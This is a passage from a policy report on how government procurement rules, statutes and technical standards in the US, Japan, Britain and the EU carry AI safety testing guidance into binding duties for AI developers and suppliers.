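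The other cases show that liability can extend to suppliers and to companies that buy a business. Swiss Automation supplied parts to government contractors, according to Arnold & Porter's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* (2025). In the $8.4 million case, which began with a whistleblower, the buyer of the business became liable as its successor, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* treats cybersecurity compliance as partly a matter of making accurate statements to the government. All of these companies settled, so no court decided whether they had broken the law.

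The same Act could apply to AI testing. Suppose an agency pays $10 million for a chatbot under a contract that requires the seller to test it according to NIST AI 800-2, and the seller falsely certifies that it ran the tests. If a court found that the untested chatbot was worth only $7 million to the agency, the seller could owe three times the $3 million difference, plus penalties. That loss is easier to show than the harm from a missed test under an access agreement.

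### Standards that bind agencies by statute

Some NIST documents bind federal agencies without any contract. NIST develops the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), and federal law allows the commerce secretary to make them compulsory for most federal computer systems, though national security systems have their own rules. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which the FTC used to judge Henry Schein's advertising, is one of the FIPS.

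FIPS can also make NIST's special publications binding on agencies. FIPS 200, for example, requires agencies to choose their security controls from SP 800-53. An agency that encrypts sensitive information generally has to buy products that have passed tests under another standard, FIPS 140. Makers of encryption software need to meet that standard only if they want to sell to the government.

NIST does not appear to have issued a FIPS on testing AI models. If it did, the standard would bind the agencies that use models and would affect developers only through what those agencies agreed to buy.

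### The White House memoranda on buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets purchasing policy for AI through memoranda to agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls such documents "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures for officials. The memoranda instruct agencies, so a company has no obligations under them until an agency puts the terms into a contract.

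OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, replaced a Biden-era memorandum. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to options exercised after that date to extend older contracts. It does not cover intelligence agencies, national security systems, or common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

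Agencies should, "where practicable", seek detailed demonstrations and tests in conditions close to those of actual use. They should also try to identify early whether they may use the system for "high-impact" purposes, such as decisions about someone's access to housing or credit. OMB encourages agencies to obtain enough documentation to explain the system's outputs and track its performance.

These provisions do not name a NIST or CAISI testing guide. OMB's memorandum also excludes agencies' work on testing methods for general use, which is much of what CAISI does. The exclusion leaves CAISI free to write its guides and does not stop a purchasing official from citing one.

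OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) requires every new request for bids for a large language model to include terms on the principles that the model be truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB issued it on 11 December 2025 to carry out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

Agencies have to request at least four things from the seller:

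- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises training, risks and benchmark scores
- resources that help users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. For example, it can request the methods and results of bias evaluations, or details of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable.

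M-26-04 names neither NIST nor CAISI, so a seller could submit results from an evaluation that followed NIST AI 800-2 or from one it designed itself. Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for allowing sellers to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable".

The memorandum makes false answers riskier for sellers, because in it OMB tells agencies to describe the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". That wording supports ending the contract if a seller refuses to correct a problem. It would also help the government in a False Claims Act case, although after *Escobar* it would not be enough alone.

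Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its purchasing staff on 8 May. The instructions link to a NIST publication, SP 800-59, which is about identifying national security systems, not testing AI. M-26-04 will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has drafted a standard clause for large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March 2026. On 17 June, it asked for comments on a revised draft (GSA, 2026).

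The final clause took effect on 19 October, with changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA issued it as a class deviation, the device the defence department used to specify the version of SP 800-171. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA also planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November.

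The clause applies when an agency buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. It does not cover tools that a contractor uses only internally. Its main testing terms allow the government to run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and to suspend the model's use at any time.

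The contractor must report within seven days any material change that substantially weakens the model's safeguards, increases bias or makes its answers less truthful. The contractor would need to run tests to know whether an update had done this. The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. If compliance depends on how an agency sets up the model, the contractor must supply guidance and documentation.

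Neither Will nor Wiley reports that the clause refers to a CAISI guide. Wiley mentions NIST SP 800-53 only because GSA based a definition on that document's treatment of open-source software. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, had asked GSA to model the clause on NIST's Risk Management Framework.

CAISI's guidance could still affect contractors through the government's own tests. The clause doesn't specify a test method, so an agency could follow NIST AI 800-2 in its assessments without amending the contract. The guide would then shape how officials judged a model, though the contractor could still test it another way. Contractors might not know which method officials had used, because the June draft allowed unannounced tests with undisclosed benchmarks (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding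 Requirements*). Undisclosed benchmarks are harder to train for, but they also make it harder for a contractor to challenge a poor result.

### British public purchasing

Britain does not appear to require public bodies to use UK AISI's material when they buy AI. The government's main guidelines on AI procurement date from 2020, three years before the institute opened. A policy note first issued in 2024 offers buyers sample questions about whether a bidder used AI to write its bid and whether its service relies on AI, but the questions do not set a method of testing. A department could probably ask bidders for results from Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation program, if they were relevant to the purchase. Japan has gone further by giving its ministries a checklist for buying generative AI.

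### The limits of buying power

Procurement terms bind only those who sell to the government, directly or through someone else, so a developer that sells only to consumers and private companies can ignore them. OMB notes that agencies often buy models through resellers rather than from the developer, and that how much they learn about a model then depends on the developer's willingness to help.

Testing required by a purchase contract also usually comes too late to prevent a dangerous release, because agencies mostly buy models that are already on the market. A contract could require evidence that the developer tested the model before releasing it, but the only penalty for a developer that had not done so would be losing the sale.

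Large suppliers can also bargain. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of GSA's June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Nvidia argued that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA passed duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. It also capped a contractor's liability for the cost of shutting down a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the order's value. Some of these changes may have improved the clause, but a small supplier would have been less likely to get them.

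A company can refuse the government's terms if it is willing to lose the business. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA's first draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The government can drop its own terms just as easily, because a duty that exists only in contracts lasts only as long as officials keep writing it into them. The defence department can accept a variance for one bidder, and it suspended outside certification for thousands of companies with two memos.

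A buyer also doesn't have to use its power for safety. M-26-04 is mainly about truthfulness and political neutrality, and a seller could satisfy it without testing whether its model can help someone build a weapon. According to LexBlog, GSA's March draft would have stopped contractors from citing their own discretionary policies as a reason to refuse to produce outputs. Developers use such policies to make models refuse dangerous requests.

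## Japan's AI Promotion Act and government purchasing rules

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties and does not mention testing. But a company selling a chatbot to a Japanese ministry may have to meet requirements that officials drew from the Japan AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide. The Digital Agency's *Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), known as DS-920, sets these requirements. Its purchasing rules bind officials, who pass them on to suppliers through specifications and contracts.

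### What the Act asks of companies

The Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) became law on 4 June 2025 and mainly encourages AI. It requires the government to support research, widen access to computing facilities and train specialists. It also set up an AI Strategic Headquarters to draft a national AI plan. The prime minister chairs the headquarters, and all other ministers are members.

Article 7 applies to anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or who uses AI in a business. In the government's English translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), these businesses are "to endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries by using AI. They also "must cooperate" with national and local government measures to promote it.

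The words "to endeavor" create what Japanese lawyers call a duty of effort (*doryoku gimu*). People under such a duty must try to do something but usually face no penalty if they fail. Since April 2023, for example, all cyclists in Japan have had a duty of effort to wear a helmet, but the police cannot fine those who ride without one.

A duty of effort can be the first step towards a stricter rule. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1985, employers only had to make an effort to treat women equally in recruitment and promotion. In 1997 parliament replaced this with a ban on discrimination, which took effect in 1999.

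Under Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act, businesses "must" cooperate with the government. The drafters chose softer wording for research institutes and citizens, who are to endeavour to cooperate under Articles 6 and 8. Some summaries treat the whole of Article 7 as a duty of effort, but the text supports that reading only for the part about using AI.

The stronger wording makes little practical difference. The Act does not define cooperation, set a penalty for refusing it or let an official order a company to provide it. Article 7 is also one of several articles on "responsibilities" (責務). Japan's Cabinet Office had already given them that label in its January 2025 briefing for the bureau that checks government bills, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025). In Japanese statutes, articles of this kind usually state what parliament expects of a group of people, and other articles create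 enforceable duties. The AI Promotion Act has no articles that create enforceable duties for businesses.

If the government asked every developer to test its models with the questions in J-AISI's guide, nobody could fine a developer for refusing, even if Article 7 required it to cooperate. Officials could argue that Article 7 does require this, but the developer could reply that the guide is not a measure "implemented by the national government", because J-AISI is part of a public corporation that is legally separate from the ministries.

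### Guidelines and investigations

Article 13 requires the government to "establish guidelines in accordance with the purport of the international norms" so that people develop and use AI appropriately. It does not name the norms, but they are most likely the G7's Hiroshima Process documents.

Parliament also wanted the guidelines to help spread AI. In a resolution attached to the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議*, the House of Councillors asked the government to give full weight to the benefits of adopting AI as well as minimising its risks. It also called for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human ethics, values and goals. Such resolutions are not legally binding, though ministries usually take them seriously.

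The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025. According to the summary in DS-920, they call for the state to lead by example in using AI, improve public understanding of it, study how best to govern it, and account for its own use. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines but does not require companies to follow them. A company that ignored them would at most have failed to cooperate under Article 7.

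Article 16 requires the government to follow developments in AI and analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of it has infringed citizens' rights. The government must then consider how to respond and, based on the results, give companies and others guidance, advice or information, or "take other necessary measures".

That last phrase is broad, but Japanese officials generally need specific statutory authority to restrict anyone's rights, so it would be a very weak basis for ordering a company to withdraw a model. Article 16 also does not give officials the power to enter premises or demand documents, which South Korea's science ministry has under its own AI law. Article 25 lets the AI Strategic Headquarters "ask for necessary cooperation" from a company if the Headquarters finds this particularly necessary, but the company can decline.

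An investigation under Article 16 is more likely to follow a harm than prevent one. The article would suit a case where criminals had used a chatbot to defraud people, because there would be victims whose rights officials could examine. It fits less well when a model might help someone build a weapon but has not yet done so. Officials could still study such a model under their general duty to follow developments in AI, if its developer was willing to share it.

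### How officials can press companies without penalties

Japanese ministries have long relied on administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), in which officials ask a company to do something they have no power to order. A bank or telephone company may find such a request hard to refuse because it needs the same ministry's approval for other things. The company may also prefer an informal request to a new law.

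The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 limits this practice. Officials must stay within their ministry's responsibilities and may not treat a company unfavourably because it declined to follow guidance. They must also make clear what they are asking for, why, and who is responsible for the request. The company can normally ask for these points in writing.

The Supreme Court had set a similar limit in 1985, in a case where Tokyo's government withheld a building permit while urging a developer to negotiate with the neighbours. The court held that officials could delay the permit while the developer was cooperating, but normally not after it had clearly refused. An AI developer that declined a request to test its model would have the same protection, although it might struggle to prove that a later setback was punishment for refusing.

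In October 2025 the government publicly asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright in manga and anime with its video generator, Sora 2. Officials can make such a request without invoking Article 16, but the article gives them a clearer basis for it, and Article 7 lets them cite the company's duty to cooperate. These requests probably work best on companies with a large business in Japan, because a foreign developer with few Japanese customers and no licence to protect has less to lose by ignoring them.

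Publicly naming companies is another way to put pressure on them. No article of the Act mentions it, although press reports on the bill said that the government would be able to name companies that misused AI. The closest wording, in Article 16, allows the government to provide information to businesses "and other people". That would cover a public warning about a dangerous product, which would often have to identify the company to be useful.

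Other Japanese laws are more explicit about when the government can name a company. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act lets the labour minister publish the name of an employer that breaks certain rules and then ignores a formal recommendation to comply. The ministry first used this power in 2015, against a clinic that had dismissed a pregnant employee. The AI Promotion Act has no equivalent procedure, so a company would not know what it had to do, or by when, to avoid being named.

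A court case about food poisoning suggests what the government could do without explicit statutory authority. After a large outbreak of *E. coli* in 1996, the health ministry announced that radish sprouts might have been the cause, and growers sued. In 2003 the Tokyo High Court held that the ministry had not needed such authority, because it had published its findings to inform people and not to punish the growers. But the court also ordered the state to pay damages, because the ministry had announced uncertain findings in a way that unfairly harmed the growers' business.

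By that reasoning, the government could probably name an AI company to warn its users of a real danger. Its justification would be weaker if it named a company only for refusing to follow a testing guide. Officials would also need to be careful with safety test results, which can be as uncertain as the early findings in an outbreak.

### From the Act to the institute's guide

The AI Promotion Act does not mention J-AISI. The institute's parent body is an incorporated administrative agency, a type of public corporation. Article 25 lets the AI Strategic Headquarters ask the heads of such agencies for documents, opinions and explanations, which gives ministers a formal way to seek the institute's advice. The article gives the institute no authority over developers. The government plans to enlarge J-AISI, but a larger staff would not give it that authority.

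The Act also does not mention the AI Guidelines for Business, the main Japanese guidance for companies. The internal affairs and economy ministries first published these guidelines in April 2024, more than a year before the Act, and issued version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The introduction to DS-920 describes the separate guidelines of 19 December 2025 as made under the Act, and the Guidelines for Business as support for companies' voluntary efforts.

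The links from the Act to J-AISI's guide are therefore loose, and they meet in DS-920. The table gives the wording of each link, with the Japanese translated.

| Document | Document it leads to | Wording of the link |
|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act, Article 13 | Guidelines of 19 December 2025 | The government is to "establish guidelines"; the Act gives no title |
| J-AISI's guide | AI Guidelines for Business | The guide takes its six "key elements" of AI safety from them |
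| DS-920 | Guidelines of 19 December 2025 | DS-920 takes them "into account" in setting its aims |
| DS-920 | AI Guidelines for Business | Officials who buy or use generative AI "need to" act in line with the common principles |
| DS-920 | J-AISI's guide | A footnote lists "version 1.1" among the sources of the procurement checklist |

The fourth link has the most direct effect on suppliers. The AI Guidelines for Business contain ten common principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, which companies are free to ignore. But the first requirement in DS-920's procurement checklist is that a supplier can declare that it understands these principles and is acting on them. The suggested evidence is a completed checklist from the guidelines. A company that has never looked at the guidelines may therefore have to work through them before it can win a government contract.

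### Who has to follow DS-920

A government committee on digital policy approved the first edition of DS-920 on 27 May 2025 and the current edition on 12 June 2026. The government labels DS-920 "Normative", meaning that officials must follow it when they build and manage government information systems. The Digital Agency checks ministries' plans for generative AI as part of its general oversight of government IT. Companies and members of the public generally cannot sue a ministry for departing from an internal rule like this.

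The rule does not apply directly to suppliers. According to a note in DS-920, officials have to secure compliance through the purchasing procedure, the contract and their supervision of the supplier. The White House's AI procurement memoranda work in much the same way, but DS-920 gives officials far more detailed material to use.

DS-920 does not apply to every system. It excludes systems that handle:

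- specially designated secrets, the most sensitive category of state secret
- important economic security information, a category that parliament created in 2024
- other documents that officials have to treat as secret
- sensitive information about national security or public order

The Japanese government's most sensitive uses of AI therefore fall outside these rules. DS-920 also does not bind incorporated administrative agencies, one of which houses J-AISI, though the government "expects" them to act in line with it. Local governments can use it for reference.

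The first edition covered only systems that generate text. The second covers systems that take text or speech as input and produce text, images or speech. It sets few specific requirements for AI agents or for systems that generate video, but ministries must include both in their reporting and oversight. These oversight rules applied from 1 July 2026, and most of the second edition took effect on 1 September.

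Each ministry has a chief AI officer, who decides whether a planned system is likely to be high-risk. To help decide, the officer uses a short form that covers whether an error could do serious damage, whether the general public will use the system, and whether staff will check its output before anyone relies on it. The officer must report likely high-risk projects to an advisory board of outside experts and officials.

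The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a member of this board and part of its secretariat, which the Digital Agency runs. The board advises ministries on how to reduce the risks of particular projects, collects reports of serious problems, and reviews DS-920. J-AISI therefore has a say in how the government revises a rule that draws on J-AISI's own guide. The board is advisory and cannot veto a purchase, and the ministry's chief AI officer makes the final decision on how risky a system is.

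### What the checklists contain

DS-920 has two checklists for purchases. The procurement checklist helps officials write the specification, the document in which the ministry tells bidders what it wants. The contract checklist covers matters such as who owns the system's output and what the supplier must do after an incident.

Under Section 6.3.2, officials are to put requirements from the procurement checklist into the specification, but they only have to "consider" putting items from the contract checklist into the contract or specification. They should also think about adding their own requirements if the risks call for it.

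The procurement checklist contains 33 requirements. Twenty are basic items, which officials should include as a rule. Another seven become basic items in certain cases, such as when the public will use the system or it will handle personal data. The remaining six are optional and can earn a bidder more points.

J-AISI's influence is clearest in the part of the checklist on what the system itself must do. Its ten headings match the ten perspectives in J-AISI's guide almost exactly and follow the same order, from the control of harmful output to verifiability. A separate reference sheet, which suggests ways to meet each requirement, cites version 1.10 of J-AISI's guide for 13 of the 18 requirements in this part. Two more requirements in the checklist draw on other J-AISI publications, one of them about responding to AI incidents.

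The officials who wrote DS-920 took ideas from J-AISI's guide and wrote the requirements in their own words. The guide itself does not become part of the contract, unlike NIST's SP 800-171 in US defence contracts. The main list, from which ministries copy, does not name the guide. A supplier could meet every requirement in a specification without knowing of J-AISI's role.

### One requirement from guide to contract

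Requirement 16, for example, differs greatly from its source, the question in J-AISI's guide about whether a system withholds information that people could use for attacks or weapons.

The procurement checklist turns this into a requirement that the system restrict harmful output, such as aggressive language and information about terrorism or crime. The reference sheet suggests that the supplier build in a mechanism that makes the system omit or refuse to give information about cyber-attacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when an evaluator tests it. It also suggests that the supplier measure how toxic the system's output is. As evidence, the ministry could ask for a description of the mechanism, the toxicity score and the method used to measure it.

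These suggestions are optional. The ministry can copy them into the specification, or include only the general requirement and let bidders propose their own methods. A supplier that offers a different method can still win the contract if officials find that method convincing. Like J-AISI's guide, the suggestions set no pass mark, so a ministry that wants one has to set its own.

Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about a grant, and its specification includes both requirement 16 and the detail about weapons. Because the public will use the chatbot, three further requirements become basic items. They require the supplier to make clear that a machine wrote the answers, prevent the chatbot from manipulating users' decisions, and restrict biased or discriminatory output.

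The winning bidder then signs a contract that includes the specification, so J-AISI's question becomes a condition that the ministry can enforce against the supplier. Before the chatbot goes live, officials are to prepare test scenarios and check that it meets the requirements. DS-920 suggests a mix of internal and external testing, including red-teaming. After the launch, officials monitor the chatbot's output and test it again before users get a major update of the model.

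The ministry's remedies if the chatbot fails depend on the type of contract. In a contract for finished work, the supplier promises a result. If the chatbot gives out information that the specification required the supplier to block, the ministry can ask for repairs, a lower price or damages, and it may be able to cancel the contract. In a contract for services, the supplier usually promises only to work with proper care, so the ministry would have to show that the supplier was careless.

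The contract checklist steers officials towards the second type of promise for some of a system's most important features. Its notes explain that a supplier may be unable to guarantee, for example, a certain level of accuracy, because performance depends on the training data and the underlying model. They recommend that the ministry instead pay for technical help to improve performance. This is realistic, but it makes it harder for the ministry to claim money after a failed safety test.

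The contract checklist also covers serious incidents. The ministry should agree with the supplier in advance that it will limit the damage and find and correct the cause. The supplier may also have to hand over relevant data, which can include training data and algorithms, and accept an audit. A supplier that resells another company's model may not have that information, so it would need a matching promise from the developer.

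Officials can also leave requirement 16 out. They are supposed to balance the requirements against the risks, and DS-920 gives the example that limits on harmful output may be unnecessary for a system that searches large numbers of documents inside a ministry. The checklists have less effect when a ministry signs up to an online service by accepting its standard terms. Officials then check that the terms do not conflict with the checklists and consider whether they need a separate contract.

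### How the second edition changed the wording

The government softened some requirements when it revised the checklist. A September 2025 paper for the advisory board lists requirements from the first edition, including two that few suppliers could honestly promise to meet. One was that the system's output contain no harmful bias or unfair discrimination. The other was that the supplier ensure no serious harm would result if someone used the system for the wrong purpose.

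Under the second edition, the supplier has to restrict biased output and limit inputs and outputs so that misuse is less likely to cause harm. The board's secretariat explained in its March 2026 revision plan that it was rewriting requirements that left unclear what would count as meeting them. The new wording is easier to check because an official can ask to see the restrictions. But a supplier might now be able to meet the requirement with a filter that often fails, unless the ministry also specifies how well the filter has to work.

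### The delay between the guide and the rule

Officials based the first edition's checklist partly on version 1.01 of J-AISI's guide, although version 1.10 was already available when the government approved that edition. In its September 2025 paper, the board's secretariat quoted the first edition's explanation that the government would consider the changes in version 1.10 at the next revision.

In March 2026, the secretariat planned to reflect version 1.10 of J-AISI's guide mainly in the procurement checklist, and the second edition does so. The "version 1.1" in the footnote is almost certainly the same document, since the reference sheet consistently cites version 1.10. Because the checklist cites a specific version, it does not change when J-AISI updates its guide. J-AISI published version 1.20 on 7 July 2026, less than four weeks after the government approved the second edition.

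| Date | Event | Latest version of the guide | Version behind the checklist in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2025 | Government approves first edition of DS-920 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 12 June 2026 | Government approves second edition | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 7 July 2026 | J-AISI publishes version 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| 1 September 2026 | Second edition takes effect | 1.20 | 1.10 |

Version 1.10 therefore took at least 15 months to reach the rule that ministries follow. For eight weeks in summer 2026, the checklist in force was two versions behind the guide.

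The delay has some advantages. Bidders know which requirements apply, and J-AISI cannot change the terms of government purchases just by editing its guide. Officials also have time to decide which of the guide's questions would work as contract terms. DS-920 so avoids the problem the US defence department had with Revision 3 of SP 800-171.

The missing material may also matter less than it looks from the version numbers. The main addition in version 1.20 was advice on AI agents, for which DS-920 sets few specific requirements. A ministry that buys an agent can add questions from version 1.20 to its specification, because section 6.3.2 encourages officials to add requirements that the checklist lacks. But its officials would have to do this themselves, and a small ministry may not have anyone with the expertise.

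The Digital Agency has published a provisional English translation of DS-920 and its annexes, but J-AISI's web page offers version 1.20 only in Japanese. If a ministry added questions from the new version, a foreign bidder might have to rely on the ministry's specification to understand them.

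## References in technical standards and the EU code of practice

DS-920 brings J-AISI's questions only into contracts with Japanese ministries. A technical standard can spread an institute's advice more widely, because lawmakers and buyers in any country can cite the standard by number. An institute drafts a text or suggests passages, a standards body revises them until its members broadly agree, and a law or contract then refers to the finished standard. The duty to follow the standard comes from that law or contract.

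The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, so an institute's staff normally take part through their country's delegation. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. An institute that wants its methods in a standard therefore has to persuade other countries, some of which may want less demanding methods.

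### How a British code became a European standard

The British government has already taken one of its AI documents from a draft to a European standard. That document, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), is voluntary and covers how to protect AI systems from attackers, who might tamper with a model's training data or hide instructions in a web page that the model reads. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology developed the code with the National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI was part of the department at the time but did not develop the code.

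The government planned from the start to submit the code to ETSI, one of the three organisations the EU recognises as makers of European standards. The government held 12 workshops and received 123 responses to its consultation, according to the NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. Of the respondents, 80% supported the government's approach and 11% opposed it.

| Date | Step |
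|---|---|
| 2024 | The British government consults on a draft code |
| 31 January 2025 | It publishes the final code |
| April 2025 | ETSI completes a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223 |
| September 2025 | ETSI has a draft European standard ready for national bodies to consult on |
| 14 January 2026 | ETSI announces the finished standard, EN 304 223 |

ETSI's specification has 13 principles, divided into 72 detailed points, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. Under the principle on testing, developers "shall" test a model as part of a security assessment before they release it, and "should" use independent testers. This is closer to ordinary software security than to most of the institutes' work, and a company could follow it without finding out whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

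A technical specification needs only the approval of an ETSI committee. To turn it into a European standard, ETSI had to put it to a vote of national standards organisations. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that they approved it. The process took just under a year from the final British code. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that the British government plans to update its code to match the standard, so it will follow a text that other countries helped to approve.

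EN 304 223 is still voluntary. Estonia's standards body lists no EU directive or regulation connected with it (EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025)). A hospital could require a supplier to meet the standard, and an auditor could check compliance, but meeting it gives a company no special protection under EU law. ETSI is working on a document on assessing compliance, which would make the standard easier to use in contracts.

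### What NIST and J-AISI are contributing

No AI safety institute appears to have taken its own testing guide through this whole process. NIST has come closest to setting up a regular way of doing so. In 2025 it began a "zero drafts" pilot project, in which it prepares a preliminary text with public input and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. One of the first subjects was the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI, for which NIST published an outline in July 2025.

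Whoever supplies the first draft has an advantage, because a committee usually finds it easier to amend a draft than to write one. NIST's definitions could remain in the standard even if the committee changed many of the recommendations. But the standards body controls the final text and can decline the draft.

SC 42 is developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series of documents on testing AI. It published an overview of AI testing in 2025, and its other projects include one on red-teaming. These subjects overlap with J-AISI's guides to evaluation and red-teaming, and J-AISI's tasks include work on standards, but it is hard to tell how much J-AISI has contributed to any particular draft. Countries submit comments through their national bodies, so a passage J-AISI suggested would reach the committee as a comment from Japan, and ISO does not normally publish these comments.

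### Dated and undated references

A law that refers to a standard can fix the version or let the reference follow later versions. ETSI standards make the same distinction when they cite other documents. If a standard cites a particular version, only that version applies; otherwise, the latest one does.

If a law requires developers to follow "EN 304 223 V2.1.1", they must still follow that version after ETSI publishes a new one, and may have to keep using outdated tests until lawmakers amend the law. If the law says only "EN 304 223", developers must follow the new version as soon as it applies. This keeps the tests current, but it also means ETSI can change a legal duty without a vote in any parliament.

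Governments often avoid undated references for this reason. US federal regulations that incorporate a document cover only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved, and the EU lists specific versions of the standards that have legal effect under its product laws. US defence contracts, however, cited NIST's SP 800-171 without specifying a version until the Department of Defense fixed one.

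Even when a law cites a dated version of a standard, that standard may contain an undated reference to another document, such as a NIST guide. If the standard makes the guide part of its requirements, rather than listing it only as further reading, NIST could change what the law requires by updating the guide.

### Standards and codes under the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The Act gives developers several ways to show that they have met these requirements.

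Under Article 40, a developer that meets a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. For the presumption to apply, the Commission must have requested the standard from a European standards organisation and then listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption covers only the duties that the standard covers, and the Commission can still try to show that the developer broke the law. In practice, though, it would have to explain why a method it had accepted was not enough.

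No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. In the meantime, Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act let developers rely on a code of practice, and Article 56 sets out how the Commission's AI Office helps produce one. Independent experts led the nine-month drafting of the current code's safety and security chapter. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, they describe the chapter as "a way of complying" with part of the Act. The Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board found the code adequate on 1 August 2025.

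| What the developer relies on | Legal effect | Available for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity with the duties it covers | Apparently not yet |
| A code assessed as adequate | The developer can use it to demonstrate compliance, but gets no presumption | Since August 2025 |
| Another method | The developer has to show the Commission that the method is adequate | Yes |

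The EU amended these rules in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The original Article 56 allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. The amendment removed that power and requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. In the recitals, which explain the amendment's purpose, lawmakers wrote that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

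A company can refuse to sign the code, but it must still comply with Article 55. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines make signing more attractive. The Commission planned to focus on whether signatories were following the code. Other companies would have to explain how their own measures complied with the Act, for example by comparing them with the code, and could expect more requests for information.

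### What the code requires on testing

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (10 July 2025) contains ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. Signatories have to consider at least four risks: loss of human control, harmful manipulation of people, help with cyber-attacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They can choose their own test methods, such as benchmarks, red-teaming or experiments that measure how much a model helps a person with a task, but they have to include open-ended testing, which may uncover problems that nobody thought to look for.

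Appendix 3 sets the quality standard for the tests. They must measure what they claim to measure, produce results that others can reproduce, and draw out the model's abilities at least as well as state-of-the-art methods do. A signatory that expects skilled criminals to misuse its model cannot rely on a few simple prompts to test it. The testers need suitable expertise and enough computing power and time. The code suggests that 20 business days is adequate in most cases.

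Signatories must also appoint qualified independent evaluators from outside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access that these evaluators should have, which can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, and versions with the fewest safeguards. The code allows two exceptions:

- the model is as safe as, or safer than, another model that has already been through a suitable assessment
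- the developer has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed

The second exception could matter a great deal because few organisations can test for capabilities such as helping with biological weapons. A developer that relies on it must still account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer submits the results to the AI Office in a model report. It describes its tests and how it drew out the model's abilities, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also supplies the outside evaluators' reports, or explains why it used no outside evaluators. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, with a short delay allowed in some cases, so the AI Office may have no time to object before release. Signatories have to keep their records for at least ten years,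 but publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Whether an institute's guide counts as the state of the art

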